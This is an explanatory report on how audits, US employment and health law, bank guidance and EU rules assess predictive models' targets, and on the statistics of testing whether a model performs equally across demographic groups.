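Many security audits and product certifications assess controls or management, because those are easier to compare between companies. The same auditor can use one set of criteria for a payroll firm and a hospital software company. Judging a prediction target requires knowledge of the field, and specialists may disagree. For example, a certification body would have to make a medical and moral judgement to decide whether chronic conditions are a better measure of need than avoidable hospital stays, and few buyers have asked it to do that.

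Assessors also rarely have the data needed to test the target. A SOC 2 auditor sees logs and approvals, and an ISO auditor sees policies and minutes. Neither normally receives patients' scores along with a separate measure of the patients' health, which the 2019 research team had.

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, AI vendors help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians may have made mistakes too, so the difference isn't a precise measure of the AI's errors. But comparing the two judgements gives Medicare a reason to investigate, which an audit of the vendors' passwords or policies would not have done.

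The buyer's decision is the hardest thing for an outside assessor to see. According to the California letter, the University of California San Francisco found that a model it used for double-booking put patients from poorer and marginalised groups into shared slots more often than others. An assessor at the software company's offices could have confirmed that the model predicted absences well without learning this, because the harm came from how the clinic used the scores.

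Because the federal disclosures are ending, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update. Buyers who want to review the target themselves should also ask for its exact definition and the patients' scores. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may have nobody to run the analysis. Small clinics would therefore gain the most from an accreditor that ran it.

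## Which laws and rules do ask whether the target fits?

American employers have had to answer a version of this question for more than fifty years. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down the company's requirement that workers have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and neither was "significantly related to successful job performance". The ruling established the doctrine of *disparate impact* under Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking requirement can be unlawful because of its effects, even if the employer didn't mean to discriminate.

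### What the Uniform Guidelines require

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), later turned this principle into a procedure in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The guidelines cover anything an employer uses to make hiring or promotion decisions, which would include a predictive model.

The process starts by comparing selection rates. If a model picks 100 of 200 men (50%) and 70 of 200 women (35%), the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of *adverse impact*. The employer must then change the selection procedure to remove the impact or show that the procedure is valid. Otherwise, the agencies consider it discriminatory.

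The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

- *Criterion-related* evidence shows that scores predict important parts of job performance, or at least correlate with them. A delivery company might check whether drivers with high scores make fewer mistakes.
- *Content* evidence shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist.
- *Construct* evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as patience, that matters for doing the job well.

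In a hiring model, the target usually serves as the criterion, so a model trained on biased supervisors' ratings could seem valid by predicting more of those ratings. Under the Guidelines' technical standards, a criterion should represent important work behaviour or results, and employers should examine it for "freedom from factors which would unfairly alter scores" of any group. An assessor could therefore reject a model because supervisors rate women lower than men for the same work.

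The rules for construct evidence require more. Under the Labor Department's copy of the Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an employer needs data linking the test to the construct, and the construct to important work behaviour. If the same rules had applied to the health-cost algorithm, its developer would have had to show that its scores measured health need, not only that they forecast bills well.

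The evidence must also suit the way the employer uses the score. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking the people who pass, if ranking has a greater adverse impact. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact, so a validity study should include a search for alternatives.

The Guidelines' main weakness is that an employer whose model selects every group at similar rates doesn't have to validate it, even if the target has nothing to do with the job. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. They also let employers use some easily recorded criteria, such as absenteeism and length of service, without a full job analysis if they can show that these matter in their workplace. A small employer may have too few staff for a criterion-related study, and the EEOC (2000) text doesn't require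 it to hire people just to make one possible.

### When height and weight stood in for strength

The Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned an employer with no evidence for its proxy. Alabama rejected Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate who had studied correctional psychology, for a job as a prison guard because she weighed less than 120 pounds. The state also required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall. Nationally, the two rules together would have excluded 41.13% of women and less than 1% of men.

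The Court accepted these figures over Alabama's objection that they described the whole population rather than its applicants. It reasoned that women who knew they were too short or too light might never have applied. Applicant records would have left these women out, just as a clinic's records leave out people who never book because they can't travel.

The state then argued that height and weight were related to strength, which guards need. But it didn't specify how much strength the job took, and it produced no evidence linking strength to height or weight. The Court ruled against both requirements. If strength was what mattered, it said, Alabama could adopt and validate a test that measured strength directly. (Rawlinson didn't win everything. On separate grounds, the Court let the state keep women out of jobs in close contact with inmates at its maximum-security prisons for men.)

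Alabama used height and weight as entry requirements, not as a model's target, but the same reasoning applies. The state used these two easily recorded numbers in place of strength, the quality it meant to assess. Anyone defending a proxy target needs the evidence Alabama lacked, and should expect to be asked why they didn't measure the quality itself.

The case also shows that the result can depend on which construct the employer names. Three justices thought it could have been different if Alabama had argued that guards need to *look* strong, because height and weight measure the appearance of strength much better than actual strength. A reviewer should therefore get the employer to name the construct before looking at the evidence, or the employer can choose whichever one its data happen to fit.

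### The Guidelines in December 2026

The federal government is now abandoning this framework. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June, concludes that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others.

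The opinion treats aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements as presumptively job-related. An employer would lose only if its practice were irrational or arbitrary, "with no plausible job-relatedness". Alabama would probably have won under that standard, because bigger people tend to be stronger. Most proxy targets would pass too, because developers rarely choose one with no plausible connection to the job.

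The opinion doesn't have the force of law (law firm Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), and employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Under the basic test Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, once a worker shows that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

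According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC has decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints. That leaves enforcement to private lawsuits and state agencies. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the decision, pointing to the growing use of AI hiring tools that can be biased.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its version of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives target dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect, and warns that such dates often slip. Even if they hold, the EEOC's Guidelines would remain in place through December 2026.

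The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, has already removed the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

Rescission would matter less if courts kept using the same methods. The Guidelines were never binding as a statute is, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as EEOC (2026) acknowledges. Judges followed the Guidelines largely because they reflected accepted practice among psychologists, and that practice will still exist. But the *National Law Review* article describes it as an open question whether courts will still find the Guidelines persuasive.

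### Banks

Bank supervisors took up the problem because a bad model can cost a bank a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They told banks to have people independent of the developers evaluate a model's "conceptual soundness" and check that its design suited its intended use. Any proxies in the data had to be "carefully identified, justified, and documented".

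Suppose a bank wants to price 30-year mortgages and trains a model to predict default within the first year. A validator could object that early defaults are weak evidence about losses in year ten. The bank's risk managers could then restrict the model or refuse to use it because of its target, without anyone first having to find a difference between groups.

But the review is meant to protect the bank, so a target that predicts the bank's losses well can pass even if using it is unfair to some applicants, although fair-lending laws may then apply. In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with more flexible guidance, aimed mainly at larger banks. The new guidance still includes a review of conceptual soundness and, like SR 11-7, is not binding.

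### Hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in healthcare programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both predictive models and paper checklists. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one.

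The search therefore covers a model's inputs, not what it predicts. The health-cost algorithm left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have listed it because of those inputs. A careful hospital might then have compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, but another might have checked only for unfair treatment of women and older people and found none.

The rule also bans discrimination through such tools, whatever their inputs. A hospital could comply by dropping a model with a bad target, but a regulator would have to prove discrimination, and a poor measure of need alone wouldn't be enough. Federal regulators are unlikely to pursue cases that rest only on unequal results. Crowell & Moring quote a presidential order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

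### Federal agencies

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets rules for US agencies on their own use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt a set of minimum practices. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers its intended purpose and the "quality and appropriateness of the relevant data".

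"Appropriateness" is broad enough to include the target. If a benefits agency wanted to find fraud but trained its model on overpayments, as France's CNAF did, a reviewer could write that the data don't suit the purpose. That finding could lead the agency to stop using the model, because agencies have to stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the minimum practices.

Whether an assessment checks the target's fit depends on the agency, which reviews its own system. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to compare the score with an independent measure. An assessment could approve the data as appropriate because they are recent and complete, without checking whether the target fits the decision.

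### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the wording closest to a requirement for construct validity. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, must examine their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The data must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, and the technical documents must state what the system is "designed to optimise for".

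An honest developer of the health-cost algorithm would have had to write down and defend the assumption that bills represent health need. The separate duty to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" would have helped much less, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately.

For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the developer carries out the assessment itself. National authorities can later inspect the documents and order the developer to correct the system or take it off the market, so they could in principle reject a system because of its target. Like most certification schemes, the Act relies on the developer's account of the system's intended purpose, although a customer that puts the system to a new high-risk use can take on the developer's duties.

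These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

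This audit doesn't require the auditor to find out what a score measures or whether people with high scores do the job better. A tool that chose applicants at random would do very well, because it would select every group at about the same rate, while a fair test of lifting strength for a removal company might do badly because women would pass at a lower rate.

The calculation resembles the first step of the Uniform Guidelines, but the Guidelines call for evidence of validity when the gap is large. Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio and doesn't require an employer to justify a gap or stop using the tool. An auditor therefore couldn't reject a model because of its target or anything else the audit found. The published figures can still help an applicant who suspects discrimination, since a Title VII claim also starts by showing that a practice had unequal effects.

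### Should the review be compulsory?

The case for requiring a review of the target is that the people harmed by a bad one can't see it. A rejected applicant doesn't know what the model predicted, and a sick patient left off a list may not know the list exists. Developers have little reason to look for the problem, and many buyers don't check. The employment rules also show that such a review is possible. Psychologists have validated hiring tests for decades, and employers still use them.

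The Justice Department opinion argues against these requirements. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer. It argues that employers are less likely to try new ways of hiring because they have to pay for the study and may have to pay again to defend it in court. The opinion doesn't estimate the cost or how many useful practices employers have abandoned, but the worry is reasonable, especially for small organisations. A clinic might stop phoning patients about rides if it had to commission a formal study first.

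The shortage of qualified reviewers may be harder to fix than the cost of reviews. Employment testing has a profession with shared standards, but few people have both the statistical training and the knowledge of medicine or policing needed to judge a prediction target in those fields. A legal duty to review targets would increase demand for reviewers faster than the supply of people able to do the work. Weak assessors would probably only check that the paperwork was complete.

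The opinion's constitutional objection applies mainly to what triggers a validity study. Under the Guidelines, an employer can avoid the study by bringing its selection rates closer together, which gives it a reason to do that and keep a poor test. A law could instead require evidence for the target of every model used in certain decisions, whatever the model's effect on different groups. That would remove the incentive and also catch targets that are equally bad for everyone, but far more models would need a review.

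The burden would be easier to justify if the duty depended on what a person could lose. When a model's use could lead to someone losing a job, their liberty or medical care, it seems reasonable to require a written account of the ideal and actual targets, and a comparison with an independent measure wherever one exists. A hospital that already holds diagnoses and test results could make that comparison with far fewer than 34 items of documentation. The written account alone would be enough for a model used to choose who gets a phone call offering a ride.

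## What would it take to show that a model performs equally well across populations?

A vendor who claims that a model performs equally well for everyone might mean that it catches the same share of true cases in every group, that a score of 70% indicates the same risk in every group, or that healthy people in every group have the same chance of a false alarm. These claims can conflict, so a reviewer has to decide which one matters before looking at the results.

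### Choosing the measure

The choice of criterion depends on what harm a mistake does. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) base the choice on the clinical use and the kind of disparity at issue, because many of the criteria are mathematically incompatible.

In *KAISEN*, an audit method tested on artificial patient records, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examine three hospital decisions. For each, they ask who reads the score, what that person does next, and what harm follows from a missed case or a false alarm. For sepsis warnings, they compare the share of cases missed in each group, because each hour's delay before effective treatment in septic shock is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. They hold the alarm rate fixed, since a hospital could catch every case by raising an alarm for every patient.

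For patients about to leave hospital, Roy and colleagues again compare missed cases, because a patient whom the model misses goes home without support, while a false alarm only wastes resources. This comparison works if the hospital can visit everyone the model flags. If it has only a few nurses, calibration takes priority, as in the care programme discussed earlier, and the reviewer should instead compare the needs of patients from different groups who have the same score. If readmissions are harder to predict in group B than in group A, equal sensitivity, which means catching the same share of readmissions in both groups, would require a lower cut-off for B. Some patients in B would then get visits ahead of patients in A who need them more.

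False alarms matter more when doctors use a predicted risk of death to decide how to treat a patient in intensive care. A patient who would have survived may face a premature conversation about ending treatment. Roy and colleagues point out that the intensity of care at the end of life already differs by race, so a higher false-alarm rate for one group could add to that difference.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

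Suppose a condition affects 20% of group A and 40% of group B, and a model flags people in both groups with the same sensitivity and reliability.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 400 |
| True cases flagged | 150 | 300 |
| False alarms | 100 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people without the condition who get a flag | 12.5% | 33.3% |

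A healthy person in B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in A. A better model for B could lower its false-alarm rate to 12.5%, flagging only 75 of its 600 healthy people. But if sensitivity stayed at 75%, a flag would be correct 80% of the time in B and 60% of the time in A, so flags would no longer be equally reliable in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. With p for the share of a group that has the outcome (its *base rate*) and PPV for the share of flags that are correct,

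false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ.

In 2016 ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in Florida. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right about the data. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equally reliable ratings had to have different error rates for the two groups.

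Chouldechova also shows how unequal false-alarm rates can lead to unequal sentences. If judges add the same extra time to the sentence of everyone rated high risk, then among people who would not have reoffended, the gap between the groups' average sentences is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false-alarm rates. With the rates in the table and six extra months per flag, people in B who would not have reoffended would serve 1.25 months more on average than such people in A.

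Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

- in each group, the share of people who have the outcome matches their score;
- people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
- people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

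All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. If scores match outcomes, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

For any given x and y, only one value of p solves this equation, unless x = 1 and y = 0. Two groups with different base rates can therefore share the same x and y only if everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

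The experiments in *KAISEN* show the same tension. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating the scores for each group produced better calibration but narrowed that gap in only 19 of the 48.

### When a gap doesn't mean a worse model

A model's performance can differ between groups even if the model is as good as it could be for everyone. In the first section's example, the clinic scored 60 patients at 10%, 30 at 30% and 10 at 70%. At a threshold of 50%, the model caught 7 of the 22 patients who later had high bills, a sensitivity of 32%. Suppose a second group has 30 patients at 10%, 30 at 30% and 40 at 70%, with equally accurate scores. Of these 100 patients, 40 will have high bills, and the same threshold catches 28 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. Sensitivity is higher because more patients in the second group have risks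 well above the threshold, even though the model is no more accurate for them.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness because the best possible model will usually perform differently for groups that differ in health or income, however much data the developers collect. They recommend adding a comparison that reweights people so that the groups resemble each other. In the clinic's example, the reviewer would halve the weight of the first group's patients at 10% risk and quadruple the weight of those at 70%. The model's sensitivity for that group would then also be 70%, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

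The reviewer can balance the groups on their scores, as here, or on the model's inputs. Pfohl and colleagues tried both on US census survey data. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics were more or less likely to have public insurance depending on their group.

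Balancing on inputs can also let a bad model pass, such as one that scores people at random and so makes errors at the same rate for everyone with the same inputs. And a gap can still do harm even when differences in inputs explain it. If the clinic were an emergency department, the model would still miss 15 of the first group's 22 cases, and the reviewer should ask whether a threshold of 50% is too high.

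### What a biased label hides

All these comparisons assume that the records correctly show who had the outcome. Suppose a hospital's records miss 10% of true cases in group A and 30% in group B, for reasons such as unequal access to doctors, and the model's measured sensitivity is 80% in both groups.

| Per 100 true cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the records | 90 | 70 |
| In the records and flagged | 72 | 56 |
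| Missing from the records | 10 | 30 |
| True sensitivity if the model flags none of the missing cases | 72% | 56% |
| True sensitivity if it flags 40% of them | 76% | 68% |
| True sensitivity if it flags all of them | 82% | 86% |

True sensitivity could be anywhere from 72% to 82% in A and from 56% to 86% in B. With s for measured sensitivity and m for the share of true cases that the records miss, the limits are

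(1 − m) × s ≤ true sensitivity ≤ (1 − m) × s + m

More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from unrecorded cases. The model is unlikely to perform better for B than for A. It was trained on recorded cases, so it will probably detect a smaller share of the unrecorded ones, and B has three times as many of those.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, prove limits of this kind, assuming that the records may miss true cases but never include false ones. They apply these limits to COMPAS, a tool that missed 48% of the white defendants who were later arrested again. Some defenders of the tool argued that its unequal errors merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending. To test this, they suppose that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants and that the police failed to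 catch the additional white reoffenders, about 12% of all white defendants. By their formula, the true share of white reoffenders whom the tool missed could then be anywhere from about 37% to 60%. Under most assumptions about who the uncaught people were, the gaps in error rates between the groups were larger than the recorded ones, so equal reoffending would not have removed them.

For simplicity, that analysis treats the records of Black defendants as complete. The police data on violent crime described earlier suggest that more offences by Black people may go without an arrest. If so, the correction could go in the opposite direction. The method is still useful when nobody knows how many offences are missing from the records, because the reviewer can calculate how large the difference in missing cases would have to be to overturn the conclusion, then ask people who know the field whether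 a difference that large is plausible.

Trying to make a model fairer can do harm if fairness is measured against a biased label. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, trained a cost model on the artificial records from the health-cost study. Among patients with the same score, white patients had higher costs than Black patients, an apparent flaw. Adding race as an input closed the cost gap at the 55th percentile, the score at which the hospital alerted doctors. But it widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model now predicted more accurately how little hospitals would spend on Black patients.

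Mhasawade and colleagues also show that if people with the same score but from different groups differ on an imperfect but unbiased outcome, they also differ on the true one. Unbiased here means that the outcome's errors don't depend on the group once the truth is known. The reverse doesn't follow, because noise can hide a real difference. In their simulation, the gap was smaller for the noisier of two unbiased outcomes. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to finding a gap in a noisy measure than to finding no gap.

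### The data a comparison needs

The reference outcome has to come from the same procedure in every group. Medical devices don't guarantee this. Sjoding and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Roy and colleagues, compared clip-on sensors that estimate blood oxygen through the skin with direct blood tests. Black patients had dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring sensor reading three times as often as white patients. A reviewer who used sensor readings as the reference outcome for a model of breathing problems would miss more true cases among Black patients.

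The reference outcome doesn't have to cover everyone. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests a way to look for biased labels in medical images without any trusted ones, and treats the results as signs of possible bias, which a small set of carefully checked labels can then confirm. At the clinic, the second nurse could assess a random sample from each group. The sample has to include people with low scores, because they are the ones the model may have missed.

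The evaluation also has to include people the old process never measured. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a person's chance of appearing in the data depends on both the outcome and the group, even the best possible model for the recorded people can be wrong about the wider population. The blood tests in the health-cost study carry this risk, and reweighting the results can't remove it unless the reviewer knows how doctors chose whom to test.

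Collecting more records from a neglected group doesn't always help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that when a disadvantaged group's labels were even mildly biased, leaving the group out of the training data could serve its members better than including them. That result concerns training, but an evaluation has to include the group, so someone has to check its labels for bias.

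#### Inferring who belongs to a group

Many lenders and insurers don't know their customers' race, so analysts infer it from names and addresses. The usual method starts with how common each race is among people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. For race r, surname s and area g,

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

A newer version also uses first names. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked it against the races that 1.85 million North Carolina voters stated when they registered. It labelled 91% of white voters correctly but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters as white. The paper's higher accuracy figure for Black voters, 73.9%, is the share of people labelled Black who are Black.

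Such errors mix the groups together. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% for white people and 60% for Black people. If about 26% of the people labelled Black are not Black, and about 11% of those labelled white are Black, the measured figures would be roughly 65% and 78%. A gap of 20 points would look like one of 13. (This treats everyone who isn't Black as having a sensitivity of 80%, and assumes that the labelling errors have nothing to do with the model's errors.)

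Errors in inferred race are often related to what the analyst is measuring, which can make a gap between groups look larger than it is. Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance premiums, which in their data varied only with postal area, age and sex. By stated race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. By inferred race the gap was $3.42, though it would have shrunk to $1.71 if the errors had been unrelated to premiums. The method is more likely to label someone Black if they live in an area with many Black residents, and those areas probably had higher premiums. For Hispanic voters, the inferred gap was slightly smaller than the real one. A reviewer who has to infer race can't tell from the result whether it overstates or understates the gap, so asking even a sample of people to state their race would be worth the trouble.

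#### Overlapping groups and local data

A model can do well for women and for Black patients but badly for Black women. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which chest X-ray models missed diagnoses most often in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group. Overall, the models scored above 0.90 at telling sick patients from healthy ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

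The data should also come from the place that will use the model. In an outside test, the sepsis warning system from the first section was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from other patients than its developer had reported. A hospital can't learn from even an excellent national study whether its own patients are tested, diagnosed and recorded in the same way.

### How many people it takes

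Sensitivity depends only on true cases, so a large study can still contain very little evidence about it. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the number of people needed as

N = s × (1 − s) / (SE² × p)

where s is the expected sensitivity, p is the share of people who have the outcome, and SE is the standard error, which is the margin of error divided by 1.96. They suggest a 95% confidence interval no more than 10 points wide, which means a margin of 5 points either way.

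Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.05 / 1.96)², or about 246 true cases. If 5% of people have the condition, the reviewer needs about 4,920 people from the group. If the group is a tenth of the population and the reviewer samples at random, the study needs about 49,200 people in all. Sampling by group would greatly reduce that total, but the reviewer must already know who belongs to each group.

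Those numbers give a margin of 5 points for one group. In the random sample of 49,200, the rest of the population would supply about 2,200 true cases, so the margin for the difference between that group and everyone else would be 5.3 points. Comparing two small groups with 246 cases each gives a margin of about 7 points. Even if both groups' results were exactly 80%, the model could still be 7 points worse for one of them. To claim that a model performs equally well, a reviewer therefore has to state in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough cases to rule out anything larger.

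Comparing need at a given score uses everyone near the cut-off, not just the true cases. If about 30% of them need help, the same formula for a proportion gives a sample size of roughly 320 people near the cut-off in each group. If only one person in twenty scores in that range, the study needs about 6,500 people per group.

Few datasets are this large for every group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses records of 20,413 patients to predict acute kidney injury. Only 1,584 of them were Black and 508 Asian, and most would not have had the injury. One standard calculation puts the minimum sample for developing a model at 511 patients. A random sample of that size would contain about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warns that many studies that test models on new data are too small to give reliable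 answers even for all their patients combined.

### What small groups can and can't show

Suppose a group has ten true cases and the hospital requires a sensitivity of 80%. If the model catches only six, it may still meet the standard, since a model with a sensitivity of exactly 80% would catch six or fewer about 12% of the time. But catching all ten wouldn't prove that the model meets the standard, because a model with a sensitivity just below 80% would do that about 11% of the time.

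When a group has little data, the result of an audit depends on who bears the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes the opposite. For very small groups, the data will rarely be enough to overturn either assumption. Most audits start from the optimist's, which favours the developer in the groups with the least evidence.

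Roy and colleagues also point out that an audit that finds no disparity produces the same report whether the model has none, the auditors looked in the wrong place, or the group was too small for a disparity to show. In their artificial data, how often a gap reached statistical significance depended less on its raw size than on its size relative to the smallest gap detectable with the data. Auditors should therefore report the smallest detectable gap whenever they find no disparity.

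Statistical methods can partly make up for a lack of data on one group by borrowing information from similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates performance for all the groups together instead of one at a time, and reports reliable results for groups with fewer than 25 people. For instance, if a model does slightly worse for older patients and for women, such a method can make a sensible estimate for older women even if the data include very few of them.

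An estimate for older women that borrows data from larger groups is good if older women resemble other older patients and other women. If the model fails older women for a reason specific to them, such as a symptom that other patients rarely have, their few cases won't outweigh the pattern from the larger groups, and the estimate may hide the failure. Borrowing also can't correct a biased label, since it only uses the recorded outcomes more efficiently. For a very small group, a hospital may learn more by carefully reviewing each missed case than from any estimate. Pooling data with other hospitals also helps, as long as they record the outcome in the same way.

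### Who does this in practice?

The health-cost study meets many of these requirements. Its smaller group had more than 6,000 patients, it used self-reported race, and it included patients with both low and high scores. It compared the health of patients with the same score, a measure that suited a programme with few places. Its main weakness is the reference outcome, for the reasons given earlier. The sensor study used a better reference outcome, a direct blood test, but doctors usually order that test only for patients they are already worried about.

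Far more hospitals say they check their models for bias than can have checked this thoroughly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic records in 2024.

| Hospitals that used predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
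|---|---|---|
| Checked at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checked at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose by 13 points in a year, which is an improvement if their survey answers are accurate. Researchers at the University of Minnesota reported from the 2023 survey that only 44% of hospitals evaluated their models for bias. That figure is well below 73%, but it matches the share that checked all or most of their models.

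The figures probably make practice look better than it is. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, usually through their head of IT, and 21% of those using models didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. The percentages also don't show what a check involved, and even a comparison of predicted with actual costs would count as one.

Developers' own checks matter at least as much, because 80% of the hospitals that used predictive models got some of them from the company that supplies their electronic records. The survey didn't cover those companies. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive models. The small and rural hospitals that did use them were less likely to test them on their own patients, so they are the most likely to depend on a vendor's claims.

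### Is equal performance the right aim?

Suppose an emergency department sees 900 true cases in group A and 100 in group B, and can choose among three versions of a model that each raise the same number of alarms.

| Version | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 70% | 880 |
| Made equal by missing more cases in A | 70% | 70% | 700 |
| Adjusted to help B | 88% | 80% | 872 |

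Someone who cares only about equality would choose the version that catches 70% of cases in both groups, although it helps nobody and misses 180 more cases in A. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the main objection to making equality the goal. Someone who cares only about the total would keep the current version. Someone who gives priority to the group with the worst results would choose the adjusted version, which catches ten more cases in B and 18 fewer in A. Unlike levelling down, this helps one of the groups, though reasonable people could disagree about whether the gain in B justifies the loss in A.

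Researchers have proposed two alternatives to requiring equal performance. Pfohl and colleagues describe work that aims to maximize performance for the worst-performing group. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* treats fairness as acceptable performance for every group, with patients and health professionals helping to decide what is acceptable. A minimum standard is easier to check than equal performance because the reviewer can test each group against a fixed number.

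Favouring the group with the worst results is also a problem when there are many small groups, because chance alone will make one of them look bad. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% in each of 20 groups and each has 50 true cases, the lowest measured figure will typically be about 70%. A developer who kept adjusting the model for whichever group came last would mostly be responding to random variation.

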